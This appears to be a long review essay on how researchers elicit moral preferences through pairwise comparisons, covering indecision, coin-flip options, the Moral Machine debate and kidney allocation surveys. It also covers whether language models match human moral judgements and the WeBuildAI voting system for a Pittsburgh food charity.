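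The kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues would allow a sharper test, because each repeated pair appeared twice in every session. If changes come from momentary noise, two answers from the same session should differ about as often as two from different days, but if people change their minds between sessions, answers from different days should differ more often. Memory could produce that second pattern too, since some participants may remember a pair from a few minutes earlier and repeat their answer. But if the two rates were equal, there would be little reason to prefer anyone's latest answer to their first.

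## Does a forced choice capture what a person thinks?

Someone who can't decide between two patients still has to click on one, and the researcher records that choice the same way as a confident one. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) identify two assumptions behind such forced choices: that a person's judgements about single cases show how that person wants the whole decision rule to behave, and that people always have a decisive answer. They argue that both can fail because one person may hold several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting their own family, without a settled way to trade them off.

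### Preferences about the whole rule

Suppose someone wants northern and southern patients to get equal shares of the available kidneys, and has no other priority. There are two kidneys, and for each one the choice is between a northern and a southern patient. A researcher asks who should get the first kidney:

| If the second kidney goes to | First to the north | First to the south | Better choice |
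|---|---|---|---|
| the north | 2 north, 0 south | 1 north, 1 south | South |
| the south | 1 north, 1 south | 0 north, 2 south | North |

Someone who wants northerners and southerners to get equal shares of two kidneys can't express that by answering a separate question about each kidney, because the right answer for one depends on who gets the other. Adding the patient's region as a feature doesn't help, because a weight on it can only favor the same region every time.

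Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable if what it favours in one case can depend on the decisions in other cases. Other examples are helping whoever has received the least so far, and treating two patients alike if they differ only in something like race. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal some of these priorities. This happens when the arguments for the two options balance exactly, as they do here.

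Suppose a person gives equal sharing 90% of the weight and some ordinary priority the other 10%. Their answers look just like those of someone who has only the ordinary priority but answers less consistently. A researcher has to estimate consistency from those same answers, so no number of questions can tell the two people apart. The answers fit any weight on sharing from zero to just under 100%.

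This can lead to very bad decisions. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person mostly wants two recipients to get one good each, but also slightly favours a relative. If the preference for the relative has 10% of the weight, one good each has a utility of 0.95 for this person, and giving both to the relative has only 0.10. The fitted model contains only the preference for the relative, so it gives the relative both goods.

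When the arguments don't balance exactly, the priority affects the person's answers, but a standard model represents it incorrectly. Suppose the person wants the north to get 60% of the kidneys and the south 40%, and scores a rule by minus its squared distance from these targets. One kidney each scores −0.02, both to the north −0.32, and both to the south −0.72. If the second kidney goes south, sending the first one north is better by 0.70. If the second goes north, sending the first one south is better by 0.30. Someone who averages over the two possibilities therefore prefers north by 0.20 for each kidney. A standard model fitted to their answers sends every kidney north instead of 60%.

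These results assume that people give equal consideration to every way the rule might behave elsewhere. A real participant may instead think about the current situation. If they believe southern patients get too few kidneys, they will choose the southern patient, and this does show up in the data. But the model treats the choice as a permanent preference and keeps favoring southern patients after the imbalance has gone. Another participant might alternate between north and south during the survey to be fair, which would look inconsistent. Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities may explain some of the inconsistency researchers find.

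One remedy is to include the history in the question. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) asked 33 people to allocate a scarce cure in an imaginary epidemic. Each of the 20 questions compared two policies over three phases. Participants saw how many people in each of six groups, such as the elderly, caregivers and essential workers, would be cured, die or remain at risk. They then chose a policy and gave a short reason.

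The model by Chen and colleagues is a Bradley–Terry model in which a group's priority can run out:

R = w₁ min(x₁, c₁) + … + w₆ min(x₆, c₆)

Here xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight, and cᵢ is the share at which further cures for the group stop counting. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 until 40% of them are cured, and the elderly have a weight of 2 until 80% are cured. Caregivers have priority until 40% of them are cured, and then the elderly have priority. With fixed weights, caregivers would keep priority until all of them were cured.

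On average, participants gave caregivers the highest priority at first. As more people received the cure, the elderly and those who had followed public-health advice became more important. Chen and colleagues say their sample is too small to establish statistical significance. They also note that the benefit of curing more of a group levels off, as one would expect, but their formula can't produce any other shape, so this is not a finding. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that it matters who has already been cured. One participant explained a choice by pointing out that many elderly and medically vulnerable people had already been cured.

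These participants still made pairwise comparisons, but of policies and their results instead of individual patients. So the problem with the first assumption comes from what researchers ask people to compare, rather than from asking for comparisons.

### Indifferent or torn

The second assumption can fail when a person is indifferent because nothing important is at stake between the options, or conflicted because strong considerations favour each side. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that must hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

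To tell the two apart, they add up the considerations for each option separately. If the total for both options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference is small compared with it, the person is conflicted. Here are three made-up pairs of patients, with both thresholds set at 0.25:

| | For A | For B | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
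| Nearly identical patients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifferent |
| A hard trade-off | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.01 | Conflicted |
| A clear case | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Prefers A |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two pairs the same way. Flanigan and Si prove that their model is equivalent to the standard random utility models if all priorities are separable and both thresholds are zero. In that case nobody is undecided, and an even split can only come from noise.

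Whether someone is indifferent or conflicted matters because an indifferent person will probably accept whatever other people prefer, while a conflicted person may object to either decision, and the case may deserve more thought. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* In one, a participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years of life and one without dependents who would gain 20. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. A survey would have recorded only which patient the participant chose.

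### What people do with a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 choices, each between two kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. Another 60 people judged the same pairs without this option. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

If people without a coin simply picked at random whenever they were undecided, we could predict their votes by splitting each coin answer between the two patients. If being undecided had no connection with which patient people prefer, we could ignore the coin answers. Neither works:

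| | Votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin offered, each coin answer split between the patients | 77% |
| Coin not offered | 83% |
| Coin offered, coin answers ignored | 89% |

McElfresh and colleagues reject both explanations at the 1% level. Their test assumes that all answers are independent, but each person gave 15 answers, so it overstates the certainty of the rejection. The forced result is about halfway between the other two, which suggests that some undecided people lean towards one patient.

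The effect was largest in a pair where 54 of the 60 people who couldn't flip a coin chose the same patient. Of the 62 who could, 22 chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped the coin. McElfresh and colleagues describe a possible reason. When the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin.

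Forcing a choice can therefore make a tie-breaker look like a strong preference. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference implies a gap of 2.2 points, which is large for a difference of one drink. Answers to other questions would lower the estimated weight on that difference. But a linear model that assumes the same noise in every comparison can't represent a feature that reliably breaks ties and otherwise hardly matters.

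In a second survey, 132 people judged 40 random pairs each, and 106 of them used the coin at least once. McElfresh and colleagues compared five models of when people prefer the coin. Each model gives a score to each patient and to the coin, and the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. In the first model below, patient A's score is u(A) − u(B), patient B's is u(B) − u(A), and the coin's is a constant. If the constant is 1, a person flips the coin 57% of the time when the patients' utilities differ by 0.2, and 27% when they differ by 2.

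| People prefer the coin when | Best predictions for |
|---|---|
| the patients' utilities are close | 29 people |
| the utilities are far apart | 11 |
| neither patient has a high enough utility | 8 |
| both patients have a high utility | 22 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network did best for 30 people, an ordinary logit model for 5 and random guessing for 1.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that some people are sometimes undecided even when two options are not nearly equal. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence about anyone's reasons. Each model was fitted to 20 answers and tested on 20, so which model does best for a person is partly luck. McElfresh and colleagues included the second explanation only for completeness, since it makes little sense to flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. The last explanation is a narrow version of conflict,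 because few random pairs have a patient who is better in every respect.

The first two models also predicted the choices of people who had no coin-flip option better than the ordinary logit model did. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that indecision affects forced choices too, but the reason may simply be how the models handle consistency. All weights were limited to between −1 and 1, and in these two models the log-odds of choosing A over B are twice the difference in utility. They can therefore represent more consistent choices than the ordinary logit model can within the same limits. The third and fourth models lack this doubling, and they predicted forced choices no better than the ordinary model.

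### Learning from "I can't decide"

Flanigan and Si used simulations to test what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway, and whether it helps to let them say that they are undecided. Each simulated person had weights on five features and compared candidates for a scarce good. An active learning method chose the questions. In the first test, the method assumed a Bradley–Terry model, but people departed from it when they were undecided:

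| When undecided, people | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| choose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| follow their most important feature that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much utility the learned rule gives up, as a share of what is at stake. They are small on average, because the learned weights still point in roughly the right direction, but large in the worst single case. The weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the method wrongly counted this preference as part of their moral view in 35 of 40 runs.

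In the second test, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the method that used these reports reduced the total error in the weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forced choices left an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers left the largest error, 0.34. Learning took almost the same number of questions whether people distinguished indifference from conflict or just said that they couldn't decide.

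Reports of indecision help because they show roughly how much of one thing a person considers equal to another. If someone chooses ten extra years of life over two dependents, we learn only that a dependent is worth less than five years to them. If they can't decide, a dependent is worth roughly five years to them.

In the simulations, forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything. Letting real people say they are undecided would probably help less. The simulated people reported indifference exactly when the total fell below their threshold, so these answers gave unusually precise information about their weights. Flanigan and Si add that real participants might say they are undecided to save effort, and that the gains may be smaller when an algorithm doesn't pick the questions. Nobody seems to have tested the method on real answers yet, but the surveys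 with a coin would be a good place to start.

### Treating everyone equally

In the Moral Machine, visitors couldn't say that a car should ignore the age or gender of the people in front of it. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected the results, with 2,352 people from the United States and Britain. It asked how manufacturers should program cars, with a separate question for each feature. For gender, half of the participants had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

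When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Asking about policies instead of single crashes can't explain this difference, because the forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. In another study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considers the number of lives and whether it has to swerve, but no personal features, to one that also considers features such as age and status.

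In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording. The first two options mention killing, but the third mentions only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and tested a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose that option, including 92.6% on the question about gender. But as Awad and colleagues point out, support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

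They also argue that visitors could express a wish to ignore age by ignoring it in their answers. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been zero. This is true, but an average of zero could also mean that half the visitors favour the young and half favour the old. The large effect they did find could come partly from people who used age as a tie-breaker because they had to choose.

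Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after answering their 13 dilemmas. Each factor had its own slider, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, most did not choose the middle for humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, or legal against illegal crossing. The middle was the most common choice for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians. It was also the most common choice for social status, although people's answers to the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters. Awad and colleagues concede that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on that bias.

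Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have kept people close to those answers. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but those users may not have moved it far.

Both teams find that most people don't want cars to consider gender or status, so they agree more than their exchange suggests. Their main dispute is about age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman looked into this later, because "treat equally" doesn't specify what a car should do.

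Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the vague option with three specific ones: staying on course whoever is in the way, choosing at random, and alternating between the two kinds of victim. Each of 102 participants judged all three versions of each dilemma. Across the three versions, they chose the impartial option 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender, 74% when they were a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41% when they were a child and an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules.

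In the alternating version, all three answers mention killing, which partly addresses the objection about wording. The sample is small, but the results suggest that preferences about gender and status are largely a product of forced choices, while the preference for saving the young is not just a product of them. Some newer studies include the extra option from the start. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) cited the criticism of forced choices and gave the option to 217 students who discussed a car dilemma in small groups.

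### How people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports 2024 interviews with 20 members of the American public. Participants said which patient features should matter, explained their choices in three dilemmas about which patient should get a kidney, and discussed whether AI should have a role in such decisions.

They described several ways of deciding. Some ranked the features by importance, some dropped features to make the decision simpler, and some gave patients points for favourable attributes.

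Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which models with learned feature rules can represent. Dropping features causes more trouble. Suppose someone goes by years of life gained, but ignores differences of less than five years and goes by dependents instead:

| | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 2 |
| Patient B | 14 | 1 |
| Patient C | 18 | 0 |

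This person chooses A over B and B over C because of the dependents, but C over A because of the years. These choices form a cycle, like those of someone who picks whichever patient is better off on more features. No model that gives each patient a single utility can reproduce such a cycle. Points that don't depend on the rival, such as one for having dependents, don't cause this problem.

Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Flanigan and Si went through the same transcripts by hand and with a language model, and found that 18 of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and 8 did so in at least two of the three dilemmas. But their signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud,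 so the figure of 18 probably overstates how many were undecided.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight. At least ten must have held both views.

Interviews with twenty people are enough to show that these ways of deciding exist, but not how common they are. People's explanations may also be tidier than the way they decide. Linear models correctly predict about nine in ten choices in the larger kidney surveys, so the rules people describe must usually lead to the same choices as a weighted sum. The interviews matter more for judging whether a model's choices rest on the right reasons, and for unusual patients where the rules and the weighted sum would lead to different choices.

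### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choices are easy to answer and quick to collect. The interviews took from January to July and produced about 60 comparisons, as many as one participant in the online kidney surveys made in a single session. The answers are also easy to compare between people and countries, because nobody has to interpret what a participant meant. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that a priority stated in words can often be turned into a formula in more than one reasonable way.

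Awad and colleagues add that choosing between complex outcomes makes people weigh their priorities against each other. Someone asked about one consideration at a time can endorse all of them without saying which should take priority. This is a good reason to use dilemmas in which several things differ. But when two people differ only in gender, there is nothing to weigh, and forcing a choice just prevents respondents from answering that gender shouldn't count.

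Even when only one patient can get a kidney, a hospital could draw lots, so a survey that doesn't offer a coin flip leaves out a real policy. Offering the coin flip didn't change which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs that McElfresh and colleagues tested. Forced choices may therefore be good enough to find out which way a group's preference goes, but much less reliable for finding out how strong it is or whether the group wants the feature to count at all.

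Most of these advantages come from asking about pairs and would remain if people had a third option. The main risk is that people choose it to avoid thinking. Researchers can check for this by offering the option to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups, as Bigman and Gray did.

A third button doesn't help with priorities about the whole rule. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe these priorities in words, translating the descriptions into formulas, and then using pairwise comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. They have not yet tried this with real participants. Even with the right formulas, researchers can't use comparisons of single cases to estimate the weight of a priority that doesn't affect people's choices in those cases, such as equal sharing in the example with two kidneys. They would have to ask about whole policies, as Chen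 and colleagues did, and such questions take longer to read and answer.

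## Can language models reproduce these judgements?

The fitted models described so far know only what the survey answers contain. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can answer a kidney question without any survey data. Researchers use language models for moral dilemmas in three ways:

- They put dilemmas to a model as it is and compare its choices with people's.
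- They fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on choices people have made.
- They ask a model to predict what a particular person or population would choose.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it might always give the kidney to the younger patient and still predict correctly that 20% of people wouldn't.

### Moral Machine dilemmas

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put the crash dilemmas into words and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. A follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models released up to late 2024, most of which judged 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. The table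 shows how much more often, in percentage points, people and two families of models spared one side than the other:

| Preference for | People | GPT-4 (2023–24) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | over 90 | 90 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 30 to 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Women over men | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 50 | over 50 |
| Fit over overweight people | 20 | −10 | −10 |

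GPT-4o also favoured the young by only 20 points, while people favoured them by 50. Some models reversed people's priorities. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured people of low status and overweight people. Newer versions weren't reliably closer to people's preferences. Between Claude 3 and 3.5, Sonnet moved closer but Haiku moved further away.

Larger models match human preferences slightly better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured the distance between a model's nine preferences and the human averages for 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. The distance D falls with the number of parameters S roughly as D ∝ S^(−0.10). A model ten times as large is about 21% closer, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference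 was larger among small models.

But the human averages are an odd benchmark for a single decision-maker. If three quarters of people always saved the younger group and one quarter always saved the older one, the average gap would be 50 points, even though each person's gap would be 100. A person with firm views would look uncompromising by this measure too. To judge whether a model is unusually extreme, we need to know how far a typical person is from the average.

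The earlier results may also not measure moral preferences at all. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the choices of a small Llama 2 model. They also found that Takemoto's method of generating dilemmas had spread the characters unevenly between the two labels. If the younger group survives more often in Case 1, a model that always answers "Case 1" appears to favour the young. With balanced dilemmas, some of the models chose more or less at random on several factors.

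*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional pictures and stories that had no bearing on the question, and in some cases this shifted models' judgements by 30% or more.

Requiring one of two answers also hides how often a model would otherwise not choose. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports 1,000 answers from GPT-4o to a trolley problem. Of these, 303 were yes, 207 were no, 436 were refusals, and 54 discussed the problem without committing to an answer. Newer models can give much more confident answers. In an example from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all rated pulling the lever as permissible, with confidence of five out of five.

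### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on the same questions that people had answered in earlier kidney surveys. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the same patient as most people did. They matched people less well on number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

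The models also ranked features differently. Using the eight patient profiles from the survey by Freedman and colleagues, each model judged all 28 pairs 30 times. From the published win rates, we can calculate how often each one chose the younger patient when the ages differed, and the lighter drinker when the drinking differed:

| | Chose the younger patient | Chose the lighter drinker |
|---|---|---|
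| People | 84% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 93% |

People gave age somewhat more weight than drinking but would trade one against the other. DeepSeek-V3 almost always decided by age, and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always decided by drinking. In the dilemmas from Boerstler and colleagues, the models matched the majority where over 90% of people agreed, but often sided with the minority where people were divided. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to waiting time.

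Some of these priorities depend on the set-up. GPT-4o put drinking first when its context included its earlier answers, but age first when each question was asked separately. Swapping the two patients' positions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 5 of 14 pairs but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reversed most models' choices in the same two pairs. This is probably a mistake in the tables, because both lowering and raising the temperature seem to cause the reversal, and it mostly disappears if the two rows are swapped.

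Across those 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When a model answered the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers differed from its usual choice. Sixty runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like 60 people, so the difference doesn't prove that models are more rigid than individuals. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are studying what happens when many users consult a single system. There, the lack of variety matters because nearly everyone gets the same side of a disputed question.

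### Indecision, and a newer result that looks like the opposite

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

A year later, some of the same researchers found models that chose at random most of the time. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between patients A and B, who were identical except that B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. B had since stopped and had the same prospects of recovery as A.

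| | Chose patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Only 3.2% of people gave the kidney to patient B, and the rest left the choice to chance. Most models also left it to chance nearly every time, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose patient A. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, came closest to people's answers but gave the kidney to patient B about 20% of the time.

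The models randomised, but not because they judged patient B blameless. In a related set of questions, they rated patients about as responsible for their unhealthy behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the coin-flip study to the scenario. In this scenario, the behaviour has no effect on how well the transplant will work, so the only reason to prefer patient A is blame, which the models do not act on. They found that the wording "flip a coin" gave the same result. Their explanation is plausible, but the newer study also used different models, and changes between generations may account for part of the contrast. Either way, whether a model leaves a decision to chance in one kind of case is weak evidence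 of what it will do in another.

This disagreement with people isn't necessarily a fault. Many ethicists would agree with the models' judgements, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that people are right. But most of these models would give the wrong answer to someone who wants a stand-in for public opinion.

### Fine-tuning on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four small open models on data from the second coin-flip survey by McElfresh and colleagues. They used each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in total, for training and the last ten for testing. These are the accuracies for the most accurate of the four, together with two simple models fitted to the same data:

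| | Two options | With a coin flip as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| Small neural network | 77% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but only enough for a model with 14 billion parameters to match a decision tree. That isn't surprising, because the patients differ only in age, drinking and dependents. Once a model has learned from a few thousand answers how people weigh these three features, knowledge of the world adds little. A language model might have more of an advantage if the patients were described in ordinary prose, which a decision tree can't take as input.

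The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, which they had never done before. Over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flip a coin in 30% of cases, as in the first survey with a coin, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on about 70% of its flips, so the fine-tuned models had learned little about when people are undecided.

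Part of the problem is that the training pooled everyone's answers, even though one person may be undecided about a pair when another is not. Pooling also limits accuracy on ordinary choices, as it did for the fine-tuned GPT-2 that Keswani and colleagues compared with models of individual people.

### Predicting one person

One could instead show the language model a person's earlier choices and ask it to continue as that person would. Dickerson and colleagues tried this with 20 of each person's answers in the prompt and the other 20 for testing:

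| | Without the person's answers | With 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82% |

Giving the language models 20 of a person's answers as examples helped some slightly and made others worse, while a small network trained on the same answers did far better. The answers therefore contained enough information to predict the person's judgements, but the language models failed to use it. Newer models may learn better from examples, but this result is a reason to compare any such system with a simple fitted model before trusting it to represent someone.

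### Predicting how a population divides

A model that nearly always gives the same answer can't show how a population is split, however often somebody asks it. It may still be able to state the split if asked for percentages. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this on 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. They scored predictions by how much closer they came to people's answers than an even split would:

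S = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people's answers / distance of an even split from people's answers)

Suppose 80% of people choose A. An even split is wrong by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 90% is wrong by 10, so it scores 67, and one that predicts 100% is wrong by 20 and scores 33. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, so that questions on which people split evenly don't cause a division by zero.)

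The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These scores cover many kinds of questions, from economic games to personality tests, so they don't measure how well the models predict answers to moral dilemmas. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Letting models reason for longer didn't improve predictions.

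Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the same difficulty with everyday moral conflicts. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had. When people largely agreed, so did the models. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, a larger error than tossing a coin for each verdict would have produced.

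The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because forum users judged the original posts while the models were given versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to make them harder to recognise. The rewriting may have removed some of the details that divided people, but that can't easily explain why the models so often settled on a single verdict.

Combining several models reduced the average error only from 25 points to 22. Telling a model which values to consider, drawn at random from those people mention on similar topics, improved its match with people's judgements by 64%. These values add information about people's disagreements that the model didn't produce by itself, so somebody still has to collect that information.

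### What agreement with the average shows

Much of the evidence that language models share human morality consists of correlations with average ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. A model can get a high correlation on such a list by distinguishing minor offences from serious ones, which is much easier than weighing two patients' claims to a kidney.

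A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's despite systematic errors. If a model rated every good act two points too high and every bad act two points too low, the correlation could still be close to 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ratings by GPT-4o and an older model correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

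A model can also agree with people's verdicts but give different reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts from people and several models on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time. For everyday wrongs, people and models also picked the principles behind their verdicts, such as harm or promise-keeping. The overlap between a model's principles and a person's averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical choices.

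But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the divergence would exist even if we compared only people. The three leading models had an overlap of 0.69 with each other, much higher than the overlap between people, so asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several people.

A high level of agreement shows that a model can often predict which option a large majority prefers, which could be useful for testing survey questions before paying participants. It doesn't show how large the majority is or whether the model would judge an unusual case as people would. It also doesn't make the average worth following, because pooling choices amounts to a Borda count, which can rank first a patient whom most people would pass over for another. Because the Moral Machine's results have been public since 2018, a model that reproduces them may partly be repeating its training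 data.

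## Should a learned model decide on people's behalf?

A model that predicts people's choices well could still be a bad way to make decisions for them. Few organisations have tried letting a model decide, and one of the most thorough attempts involved decisions about donated food.

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food about to expire, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher handles over 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often picked whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations.

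### The food charity's voting models

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to build a voting system with the charity. Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count for this project. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients while thinking aloud. Eight features described each recipient, including travel time, the area's poverty rate and the weeks since the recipient last received a donation. Thirteen people later answered 50 to 100 more. Lee and colleagues fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model with linear utility to each person's answers.

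Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to the features. The 15 who completed every session then compared their two models without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78%. The fitted models had an advantage in this comparison, because many people had retrained theirs after writing their rule. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, and the volunteer whose model got 56% had written a rule that got 80%.

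One director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust the case-by-case answers the model was fitted to.

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the available recipients, and the system adds up the Borda points. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The study included only three staff members, so each had about 15% of the votes, five times as many as each person from a recipient organisation.

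Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The models seem to do better on every measure, but the test favored them. It excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take that type of food, and otherwise assumed that the system's first choice would accept, whereas real dispatchers have to deal with refusals. The greater equality also isn't evidence for voting in particular, since picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32.

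Participants generally said that being involved made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. The staff learned that some of them favoured medium-sized recipients and others large ones, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than they had assumed. The charity could have had these benefits without letting the models vote. Some of the approval may also have come from trust in the researchers. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it.

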